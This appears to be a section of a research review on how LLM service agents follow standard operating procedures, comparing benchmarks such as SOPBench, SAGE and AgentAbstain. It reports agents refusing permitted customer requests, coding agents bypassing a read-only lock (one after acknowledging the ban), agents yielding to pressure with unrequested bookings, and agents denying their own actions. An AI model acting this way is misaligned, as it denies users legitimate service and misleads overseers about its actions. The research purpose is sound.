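Even with human graders, researchers have to decide what counts as a violation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests business agents more generally, using code to flag suspicious runs and a person to read each one and judge whether it is a violation. When the patterns in the code didn't settle a kind of case, the researchers wrote a ruling and applied it to every model. One ruling turned 33 runs into violations and raised the violation rate for Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, from 17% to 22%. A difference of a few percentage points between two models therefore means little unless the same rulings apply to both.

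### Right intent, wrong action

The scores described so far show whether an agent followed the procedure, but not where it went wrong. In *SAGE*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure understanding separately from action. They tested 27 models in six simulated settings: online-shopping refunds, airline refunds, deliveries, telecom packages, property services and online education. At each graded turn, the agent had to classify the customer's situation, state its path through the SOP's graph, choose an action and write a reply.

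Three LLM judges vote on the correct classification. A program then follows the graph to find the correct path and action, so if most of the judges misread the customer, the answer key is wrong too. The scores combine as follows:

logic = 0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action

overall = 0.8 × logic + 0.2 × chat quality

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 72.6 out of 100, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 71.3. In four of the six settings (both kinds of refund, deliveries and online education), models were better at classifying the customer's situation than at choosing the next action. Shi and colleagues call this the "Execution Gap" and attribute it to the difficulty of reasoning through complex conditions.

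Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An agent earns partial credit for classification if it gets some of the fields right, but its action is scored as either right or wrong. If an action depends on three fields and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, its classification score is 80%, but it gets all three right only 51% of the time. It would then often choose the wrong action even if it followed the graph perfectly.

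The weights also make the overall score a bad guide to whether an agent is safe to use. For example, a customer might ask the refund shop for $900. The agent classifies the request correctly, verifies her identity and checks the order, but then wrongly takes the small-refund branch and pays. Three of the five steps on the correct path match, so its path score is 0.6. Its logic score is 0.4 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.64. With a chat score of 0.75, it gets 66 out of 100 overall, about the same as GPT-4.1's average across the six settings. A company choosing an agent that can move money should look at the action score alone.

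Politeness was a particularly poor indicator of compliance. When simulated customers became more hostile, the models' logic scores fell while their chat scores stayed steady, so an agent that has lost track of the procedure can still sound just as helpful. In most settings, scores peaked around the fifth turn of a conversation and had dropped clearly by the fifteenth.

*SOP-Maze* tests the same kind of judgement without a live conversation. Wang and colleagues took its 397 cases from real use of LLMs inside Meituan, a Chinese company. The model receives a long SOP and an input, usually a transcript, and must give the correct result in a fixed format. When a task calls for a free-form reply, the SOP's reference replies are numbered and the model must also give the number of the right one, so a program can grade the choice without judging the wording.

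DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode scored highest of the 18 models, with 46 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4 scored 44. Even these low scores overstate accuracy, because a wrong answer in a valid format earns 0.2 points, so a model that never answered correctly could score 20. DeepSeek and Claude each got about 33% of the cases right.

Wang and colleagues examined the wrong answers of the top three models and found that the models often took the wrong branch or skipped a step. In SOPs with many sequential steps, models tended to proceed as if a precondition had already been met. They also misread ordinary conversation. When one customer threatened to file a complaint and later said, "I'll let it slide this time," the models still treated the complaint as active. Mistakes in arithmetic or times were less common.

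The failure rate in everyday service is probably lower than these scores suggest, even for the same models, because Wang and colleagues chose scenarios and inputs that staff had confirmed as trouble spots. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *SOP-Maze* is more useful as a source of difficult cases, and a company could build a similar collection from conversations its own agent got wrong.

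## What happens when the SOP is put in the prompt: results across models

The cleanest way to measure a written SOP's effect on an agent is to run the same model on the same requests with and without the SOP. Most benchmarks instead give every model the same SOP, which allows the models to be ranked but doesn't show whether the SOP improved any of them.

### The GOPO remark

In a February 2026 paper on GOPO, a training method for sales and service agents, Xu and colleagues say that putting an SOP in the prompt has inconsistent effects on large models. They mention slight improvements for Qwen-235B and GLM-4.7, and a worse result for Gemini-2.5 on MultiWOZ, a set of booking and travel conversations.

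Readers can't check this from the paper's tables, which give one row per model and don't compare any model with and without an SOP. Gemini-2.5 doesn't stand out in the MultiWOZ scores either. The main measure, TSE, is higher when an agent completes the key parts of a task in few turns. Gemini-2.5 has the lowest TSE of the five large models, at 0.7451, but Qwen-235B, which the SOP supposedly helped, is only slightly higher, at 0.7462.

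Another table covers three of the large models when GOPO's trained planner chooses their strategy at each turn. Compared with the main results, Qwen-235B's TSE is about 0.01 higher on both of the table's shopping datasets, while Gemini-2.5's is 0.002 lower on one and 0.006 lower on the other. These changes are in the directions the remark describes, but a trained planner's instructions differ from a written SOP, and the table leaves out GLM-4.7 and MultiWOZ.

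The tables also don't score compliance separately, and a lower TSE doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke more rules. TSE falls with every turn before the agent completes the first part of the task, so an agent that uses a turn to verify the customer's identity scores lower than one that skips the check. The SOP could therefore have made Gemini-2.5 more compliant while lowering its score.

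### The same model with and without the SOP

Xiao and colleagues did make the paired comparison, in the same SOPBench experiment that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with no SOP and with a second LLM as judge. They also tested it with the SOP in the prompt and, separately, with the SOP's rules in code that blocks a forbidden call before it takes effect. The tables below show averages over three runs. The first gives the share of permitted requests that the agent completed in each domain, and the second gives the share of forbidden requests that it blocked.

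| Permitted requests completed | No SOP | SOP in prompt | Second LLM judges | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70% | 58% | 42% | 70% |
| Motor vehicles | 100% | 72% | 20% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 90% | 52% | 20% | 83% |
| Hotel | 100% | 30% | 15% | 100% |
| Library | 80% | 48% | 22% | 80% |
| University | 100% | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Online shop | 100% | 92% | 15% | 100% |
| **Average** | **91%** | **64%** | **24%** | **90%** |

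| Forbidden requests blocked | No SOP | SOP in prompt | Second LLM judges | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Motor vehicles | 60% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 48% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Hotel | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Library | 25% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| University | 8% | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| Online shop | 20% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| **Average** | **32%** | **94%** | **98%** | **98%** |

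With the SOP in its prompt, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, but completed only 64% of permitted ones, down from 91%. Both changes occurred in every domain, though in very different proportions. In the online shop, the blocking rate rose by 70 points and the completion rate fell by only 8. In the hotel, the agent blocked no forbidden requests without the SOP, but with it failed 70% of the guests whose requests were permitted.

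On the university tasks, the agent with the SOP in its prompt completed 92% of permitted requests and blocked 82% of forbidden ones, up from 8% without it. The coded rules blocked only 83%. Xiao and colleagues attribute that shortfall to permitted changes that SOPBench's scoring can't tell apart from forbidden ones. Some of the prompted agent's apparent violations may have the same cause, so the 82% may understate how well it followed the SOP.

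The same model produced all these results, so the differences between domains must come from the procedures and tasks. If a model handles one of a company's SOPs well in the prompt, the company can't assume it will handle the others well.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. Suppose 95% of a company's requests are permitted and the average figures apply. Out of every 1,000 requests, the SOP would stop 31 forbidden actions but leave about 257 more legitimate customers without what they asked for, or roughly eight for each violation prevented. A bank might accept that to prevent fraudulent transfers, but a hotel probably wouldn't to prevent unauthorised late check-outs.

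The second LLM was a much worse trade-off than the prompt, raising blocking by 4 more points but lowering performance on permitted requests by another 40. The prompt also slowed the agent down, adding a median of 0.9 seconds to tasks that took about 2 seconds without it.

### More rules, more refusals

Xiao and colleagues grouped the SOPBench tasks in this experiment by number of conditions, from 1 to 17, across all seven domains. Each cell shows the result with no SOP, then the result with the SOP in the prompt.

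| Conditions | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93% → 87% | 79% → 100% |
| 3–4 | 82% → 62% | 44% → 98% |
| 5–6 | 84% → 73% | 29% → 83% |
| 7–9 | 90% → 48% | 10% → 90% |
| 10 or more | 100% → 18% | 0% → 84% |

When the SOP had one or two conditions, the agent blocked every forbidden request and failed to complete only a few permitted ones. When it had ten or more, the agent completed 18% of permitted requests and let through 16% of forbidden ones, so its decisions barely depended on whether the SOP allowed the request.

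Tasks with many conditions come from particular domains and actions, so they may be harder for other reasons. The decline is also uneven, since the agent did better on permitted requests with five or six conditions than on those with three or four. But a drop from 87% to 18% is too large to be explained by noise.

With the coded rules, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted requests in every group, and the rules blocked at least 92% of forbidden ones. For tasks with only one or two conditions, the prompt did better than the code. Both blocked every forbidden request, but the agent completed 87% of permitted requests with the prompt and 78% with the code. The agent may give up too easily after a block. In healthcare, Xiao and colleagues found that it received the block message and could have tried again, but didn't.

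### The same text on a weaker model

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter model from the same family. It blocked 27% of forbidden requests without the SOP and 45% with it, a gain of 18 points, compared with 62 points on Flash. A company that switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the SOP's protection even if it keeps the same prompt.

With Flash-Lite, the coded rules still blocked 98% of forbidden requests, because what they block doesn't depend on the model. But the agent completed only 68% of permitted requests, compared with 90% for Flash, so the rules didn't make up for the weaker model's lower ability to complete tasks.

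The 98% partly reflects how faithfully Xiao and colleagues translated the SOPs into code, because they wrote the rules from the same public SOPs that SOPBench uses to grade the agent. A company would have to translate its own SOP, which may have gaps and ambiguities. Two of the three researchers also list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, which makes this kind of software. This matters less for the comparison between no SOP and an SOP in the prompt, although the researchers had little reason to look for the best possible prompt. A better-worded SOP might have let the agent complete more permitted requests.

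### Removing the rules in 2024

*τ-bench* had tested the reverse in 2024 by removing the company's rules from the system prompt and leaving the agent with its tools. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed with and without the rules.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 56.8% | 33.2% → 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% → 14.5% | 10.8% → 9.6% |

Removing the retail rules from the prompt, many of which are close to common sense, barely reduced GPT-4o's successes. The airline's rules are more arbitrary. For example, its baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, which no model could guess. Removing the airline's rules cut GPT-4o's successes by two-thirds. GPT-3.5 Turbo had few successes with those rules and almost as many without them, so it had probably made little use of them.

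Because the benchmark graded only outcomes, the 4.4-point loss in retail probably understates how much compliance fell.

In the ChatSOP tests from the same year, the effect also depended on the model. Putting an SOP in the prompt helped both GPT models but hurt Llama3-70B.

All these models are obsolete. Most tests on newer models either add instructions to a prompt that already contains some or take place outside customer service, so they are less direct evidence about SOPs than Xiao and colleagues' experiment. But they help distinguish three effects that a written procedure can have.

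### When the prompt helps

A written procedure is most useful when it contains something the model doesn't know and can't easily find out. The banking simulation in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this. It spreads a fictional bank's rules over about 700 documents, which the agent normally has to search during the conversation. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) ran five models in this simulation with and without three extra files in the system prompt. The files covered how to structure the conversation, follow banking procedures and search for information.

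Lim and colleagues tested the extra files under two conditions. When the prompt already contained exactly the bank documents that the task required, the files made no difference or did harm on four of the five models. When the agent had to search for the documents and often got incomplete results, the files made no difference or helped on four of the five.

The researchers then looked only at tasks on which one version of the agent succeeded and the other failed. The version with the files succeeded on 42.4% of these when the documents were in the prompt, and 62.7% when the agent had to search for them. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Averaged over both conditions, the files did not improve success, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed that they helped when the agent had to search.

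Compliance followed a similar pattern. The files reduced the number of account changes made before an identity check, but only on models that had been making such changes. When the researchers added the same requirement to the bank's tools, the unauthorised changes stopped.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports a larger gain. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, completed 46.2% of 26 business-process tasks with no written rules, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. One rule defined which questions the agent could answer. Without it, the agent responded to unsupported questions by asking for irrelevant identifiers or calling unrelated functions. Other guidance identified certain functions as unreliable. Even a much stronger model would need to be told these facts, because they are specific to one company's systems. However, the rules address the agent's failures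 on these same tasks, so they would probably help less with new ones. The surrounding program also inserted each rule only when it matched the request, rather than putting a whole SOP in the prompt.

Models may also lack the knowledge needed to use specialist software. In *OmegaUse-SOP* (2026), a test with only five tasks, GPT-5.5 completed three without an SOP, Claude Opus 4.7 completed two and Qwen3-VL completed one. All three models completed more tasks with one.

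A prohibition can also supply information, because an agent may not realise that an obstacle is deliberate. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes coding agents that bypassed a read-only lock in 87–94% of cases. When the project's instructions forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the lock in 13 of 100 cases, in one of them after acknowledging the rule and looking for a way around it.

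### When it trades one error for another

An instruction can also make the agent more cautious in general, so that it refuses more legitimate requests as well as more forbidden ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a contradictory instruction or a missing tool.

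The researchers then added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the agent to verify that every request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask the user if it wasn't. This is a general rule about caution rather than an SOP, but it resembles the warnings companies often put around one. Each cell shows the percentage correct before and after the addition.

| Model | Tasks it should do | Tasks it should stop | Both tasks in a pair |
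|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 → 84.7 | 44.0 → 75.1 | 40.1 → 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9 → 87.6 | 43.0 → 67.0 | 36.9 → 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1 → 56.4 | 79.0 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 51.2 |

Gemini and DeepSeek had acted too readily, and the paragraph largely corrected that. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, so it lost more on legitimate tasks than it gained on the others. Even a milder version, one sentence saying that the agent *may* ask or decline, reduced Claude's score on complete pairs to 55.5%. Liu and colleagues knew what kinds of trap were in their test when they wrote the stronger paragraph, so a company that has to guess what its customers will ask should expect smaller gains.

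A change in caution is different from a change in judgement, and Liu and colleagues separate them with signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of yes-or-no decisions. It measures judgement by d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of should-stop tasks declined) − z(share of should-do tasks declined)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An agent that declines both kinds of task equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it declines 5% or 95%. A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

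With the paragraph in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 41% of legitimate tasks, up from 19%, but it got hardly any better at choosing what to refuse, as its d′ rose only from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 1.32 to 1.80, so those two models also got better at choosing what to refuse.

We can apply the same formula to Xiao and colleagues' results if we count every permitted request that the agent failed to complete as a refusal. Averaged across the seven domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a d′ of 0.87 without the SOP and 1.91 with it, so the SOP improved the agent's judgement, but it also made the agent refuse far more often. For tasks with ten or more conditions, d′ with the SOP is only 0.08, so the agent was more cautious but could barely tell which requests to refuse. These values are approximate because an agent can fail a permitted request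 without refusing it. A company could make the same calculation with its own test cases.

### When it does little

Extra text in the prompt helps a model less if it already handles the task well. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* by adding an extra written procedure to SOPBench's own prompt. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the additions from training tasks, and the researchers gave the same text to larger models.

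The best addition, which Qwen refined using scores from repeated attempts, raised Qwen's score by 13.5 points. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61.7 to 67.4 and GPT-5.6-sol's from 69.9 to 72.6. Another addition, which Qwen wrote in a single attempt, lowered Sonnet's score by 2.7 points and GPT-5.6-sol's by 1.7.

Part of Qwen's gain came from making a check it had previously skipped. Without the added procedure, it made a payment whose precondition had failed, and the simulated system raised no error. The procedure included an instruction to check the precondition. The stronger models may already have been doing so, or the procedure may have suited Qwen best because Qwen wrote it. The stronger models did have room to improve, since even GPT-5.6-sol scored only about 70 out of 100.

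The effect could also reverse for a single model. On Amazon's SOP-Bench, an addition that Qwen had refined in the same way lowered Qwen's score by 19.5 points in the most basic set-up, but raised it by 6.2 points when the surrounding program reported errors to the model and let it retry. On a question-answering test outside customer service, a text refined for Qwen cut GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy from 62.0% to 13.6%, mostly because GPT-5.6-sol filled the answer field with a worksheet. A company that changes its model or the software around it should therefore retest its prompt.

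Sometimes the text improves individual steps, but too little to change the result. In Lim and colleagues' bank, the extra files made the details of account changes more accurate in all ten combinations of model and document access, yet the agents completed no more tasks overall. The median task requires eight correct changes. If an agent gets each change right 60% of the time, independently, it completes such a task about 2% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each change to 65% increases the completion rate to only about 3%.

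Long tasks like these are difficult even when the prompt contains exactly the right documents. Shi, Zytek and colleagues found that the best model in that setting, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the bank's tasks. When agents had to search for the documents, the best result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2. Finding the right rules was part of the problem, but most of the failures remained when the researchers supplied the documents.

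An average effect near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. *Skill-Use* (2026) compares 779 runs in which an agent used a written procedure with runs of the same model on the same task without one. When the agent followed the procedure closely, it completed more of the task than it did without it. When its score for following the procedure fell below about 0.5 out of 1, it completed less, often because it had committed to a prescribed tool or format and then failed to carry it through. A run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason will score badly on both measures, which probably exaggerates the link between them. Still, if an agent only partly follows an SOP, the customer may be worse off than if the agent had never seen it.

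## Why the same rules affect models differently

An SOP that gave strong protection on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much less on Flash-Lite, and a paragraph about caution that improved Gemini 3 Flash made Claude Opus 4.7 worse. Researchers have proposed several causes for such differences but have tested only some of them on customer-service procedures. Much of the evidence comes from short essays, arithmetic and everyday advice.

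### Nested conditions

In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used CC-Gen, a program that writes artificial business rules at a chosen level of difficulty. They varied the number of arguments (the values an agent must supply to complete a task, such as a baggage fee) and the depth of the if-else rules that determine each argument. The table shows the share of tasks completed as the depth rises from 1 to 3.

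| Model | 3 arguments per task | 12 arguments per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 83% → 79% → 68% | 71% → 25% → 11% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 62% → 54% → 40% | 44% → 13% → 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% → 58% → 64% | 47% → 3% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28% → 20% → 7% | 11% → 0% → 0% |

On the easiest tasks, Qwen-3-32B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well. A company that compared them only on a short, flat SOP would have seen no difference and could have missed the gap between them on nested ones. Even the small Qwen-3-8B beat Claude on the hardest tasks, so size doesn't explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that the Qwen-3 models can reason at length before they answer, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not.

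As with the bank's account changes, small errors compound. If errors are independent, a 71% success rate with 12 arguments requires the model to get each one right about 97% of the time, while an 11% success rate requires about 83%. The deeper rules therefore lowered Qwen-3-32B's accuracy on each argument by roughly 14 points, which was enough to reduce its overall success rate from 71% to 11%.

Each figure comes from a single run, so Claude's apparent recovery from 58% to 64% is probably noise. The 12-argument documents also define 12 kinds of task, which makes them longer as well as harder. The agent received each request in one message, with no conversation. The refund SOP has three nested conditions too, but they lead to one decision rather than twelve values, so it is closer to the left-hand column.

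### Many rules at once

Even unconnected rules are hard to satisfy together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing short texts under 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked every rule. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it satisfied all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

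Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so a model's chance of obeying every rule is roughly the product of its chances of obeying each one. A model that obeys each rule 98% of the time will obey seven together about 87% of the time, while one that obeys each rule 90% of the time will do so only about 48% of the time. So a small difference between models on each rule can become a large one over a whole list. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times let them handle only one or two more rules before failing.

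Some of this spread comes from the scoring. The program was supposed to check only the text between answer tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often left the tags out. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole output, which could include reasoning that the rules were not meant to cover.

The results also overstate how hard a typical SOP is to follow. Compliance fell most for rules that a model had to keep track of while writing, such as sentence counts, and hardly at all for simple either-or choices. Most of the refund rules are either-or decisions that come up at different moments, although the ban on promising a date applies to every message.

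Models also lose accuracy in different ways as rules accumulate. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, an earlier test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost much of its accuracy early. A pilot with 20 rules may therefore be a poor guide to how two models will compare when given 200.

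In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 10 to 160 rules about wording and layout. With 80 rules or more, no model produced a perfect response. With 160, two models did better when the rules were in the system prompt, two did better when they were in the user's message, and placement didn't matter for the fifth. Moving an SOP to a different part of the prompt because this helped one model could therefore make another perform worse.

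All these tests come from writing tasks. Customer-service benchmarks can't show what happens with very long rulebooks because, as *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) points out, the rules in *τ-bench* are only a few pages long and every task in a domain shares them. SOPBench gives more direct evidence, since models completed fewer requests as the conditions multiplied, but that evidence covers few models. Of the tests in Kutomanov's review, AgentIF (2025), which used instructions from working agent applications, comes closest to testing real prompts. Even the best model followed all the constraints in fewer than 30% of those instructions.

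### Long conversations

A model can also follow a rule at first and later stop. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which users set rules for the assistant's answers, such as "Don't use any pronouns." It tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last.

| Rules in force | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
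|---|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three rules added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

An SOP in the system prompt is most like the second case, since the agent receives all the rules at the beginning. When the simulated user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level, although it then fell faster than before. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on how recently the model received the rule, as well as on the length of the conversation.

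Customers also tend to explain themselves in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), 15 models performed 39% worse on average when they received the details of a task over several turns than when they received them all in one. They often guessed the missing details early and then relied on their guesses. A refund agent could make the same mistake if it assumed that an order was recent and still relied on that assumption after the customer mentioned, three messages later, that she bought the kettle in March.

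Neither test used a company's procedures. In customer service, SAGE's scores also dropped clearly by the fifteenth turn. A model following a long procedure may lose track of which step it is on as well as forget a rule.

### When the customer wants something else

*Concordat* (2026) tests the effect of conflict directly, using an airline simulation in which the agent must get an explicit yes before it changes a booking. With cooperative customers, an agent running on Claude Haiku never broke this rule in 50 tasks. When customers put pressure on it, it broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent running on GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks. One customer wanted to downgrade her family's flights and told the GPT-4.1 agent to "just do it and stop asking". The agent made a new booking she had not requested.

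The two models gave in to customers at similar rates, 23% and 26%, so in this test the customer's behaviour mattered much more than the choice of model. SOPBench found a similar weakness when simulated users pressed agents to ignore the rules.

Models differ more in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a broader test in which the system prompt sets a rule and the user asks for something that conflicts with it. GPT-5.4 followed the rule 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B only 60.4%. Across 32 model configurations, compliance averaged 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on similar requests without a conflict. Some of the prompts came from retail, finance and health settings, but each test had only one user message.

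The type of rule also mattered. Models obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. To keep an agent from acting on an account, an SOP author may therefore do better to name the forbidden tools than to ban all tools.

McCauley and colleagues also tried stricter wordings of the same rules. In the second version, they told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and in the third they also gave it a fixed refusal to use.

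| Model | Plain rule | With a warning about overrides | With a scripted refusal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| **Average of all 32** | **78.3%** | **93.2%** | **85.0%** |

The warning raised the scores of all five of these models. The scripted refusal then raised Qwen's score but more than halved DeepSeek's. In the last column, a model passed only if it both obeyed the rule and gave the prescribed refusal, so DeepSeek may often have refused correctly in its own words. Such a refusal would still violate an SOP that requires a fixed sentence, as the retail procedure in *τ²-Bench* does for transfers, but it would be much less dangerous than granting the request.

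Some models are also easier to talk out of a correct answer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), an employee replied to an agent's decision with a neutral request to double-check it. Most agents that had obeyed the rule kept to it 80–100% of the time, and those that had broken it often corrected themselves. GLM instead tended to abandon compliant answers and stick to violations. A customer who asks "Are you sure?" could therefore make one agent more compliant and another less.

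An agent that breaks a rule may still be able to state it. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), some simulated bank customers asked to withdraw from a credit product after the permitted period. In the typical case, the agent processed the withdrawal, and when the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the period had expired. Two LLM judges agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26.1% of the 287 episodes with a violation. The model evidently had access to the rule when it wrote the message, so stating the rule more clearly in the SOP might not have prevented the action.

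### Habits from training

The operator's rule may also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with problems that resemble familiar ones but come with unusual instructions. A model may still apply the standard method because its training data tied that method to that type of problem. *CircuChain* (2026) describes a similar failure in circuit analysis, where highly capable models used the usual sign conventions although the prompt specified different ones. A stronger model could therefore follow an unusual rule less faithfully than a weaker one that had not learned the standard method as firmly.

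Both results come from outside customer service. Within customer service, the best candidate for such a habit is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's persistent mixing of messages and tool calls in *τ²-Bench*. Training is a plausible explanation, but the conversations alone can't confirm it. SOP writers might still expect models to have trouble with rules that forbid something most assistants do by default, such as giving an anxious customer a specific date.

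### Rules that displace judgement

A rule that prevents a weak model's mistakes can hinder a stronger model. Khan (2025) calls this the "Prompting Inversion" in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. Khan gave three OpenAI models school mathematics problems in three ways: with no instructions, with a request to think step by step, and with a list of restrictive rules. The rules required the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and to avoid outside common sense.

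| Model | No instructions | Step by step | Restrictive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o (100 problems) | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (1,317 problems) | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

In one problem that GPT-4o got wrong without the rules, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-4o reduced the guest list by a quarter and then multiplied by 0.75 again. The rules prevented this mistake. GPT-5 made a different kind of mistake when it had the rules. The problem described one phone as "two times older" than another, and GPT-5 rejected the ordinary meaning, twice as old, and added the ages.

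The evidence for an inversion is weak. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with the rules, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the two cases Khan examines most closely ends in the right answer even without the rules. GPT-5 did worse with the rules than with the step-by-step request, but no worse than with no instructions. Khan tested only one kind of task and one company's models. A ban on common sense is also an extreme rule, although an SOP that says "Use only the information in this document" comes close.

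Even a rule that the model obeys can make its answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for explanations and advice while banning something trivial, such as commas or the word "the". The models mostly obeyed, but GPT-4o judged their answers 17–48% less comprehensive than unrestricted ones. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were restricted, confirmed the loss on three of the models. In a smaller check on those three, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims.

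The models could have done better under the ban, since three of them recovered 59–96% of the original length when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let them answer freely and then rewrite the answer to comply. The researchers conclude that the ban changes how a model plans its answer. They attribute this to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because versions of the same models without this training showed no consistent loss.

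They also tested two small models with rules that a company might use. A professional tone made answers 13% less comprehensive on Llama-3.1-8B and 20% less on Qwen-2.5-7B. Cautious legal phrasing reduced comprehensiveness by 26% and 27% respectively, and a ban on opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" reduced it by 18% and 40%. These models are old, and most customer-service replies aren't meant to be thorough essays, so the effect may be a different size in current customer-service agents.

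The mechanism is still relevant to the refund SOP, which bans promising a date. One model may explain that timing depends on the customer's bank, while another may only say that it can't discuss timing. A company could miss this difference if it graded replies one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average quality loss was 3.5% when replies were graded that way and 23.4% when they were compared side by side.

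### Requirements that nobody writes down

An SOP never covers everything, so its effect also depends on what the model infers for itself. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that recommends driving may simply prefer driving, and not have noticed this either.

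They therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. A model should choose the more demanding option, such as driving, only when the requirement holds. Its selectivity is how much more often it chooses that option with the requirement than without it. A perfect model scores 100 points, and one that ignores the requirement scores 0.

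| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that weren't there more often than DeepSeek did. Claude would have ranked first among the ten models in the study if the test had checked only for missed requirements, but it ranked fourth on the paired test, which checked for both errors.

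The researchers then stated the requirement openly and compared the effect with that of adding an irrelevant detail of similar length. Stating the requirement raised correct choices by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by at most 7 for the other models. A written rule helps most when the model would otherwise have missed the requirement. This is probably one of the simplest reasons the same SOP helps some models more than others.

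General advice was less useful. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it still missed requirements about as often, and it applied requirements that weren't there 5 points more often. The questions were about everyday choices, not company procedures, but the same two errors occur when agents handle refunds.

### One refund SOP, two opposite errors

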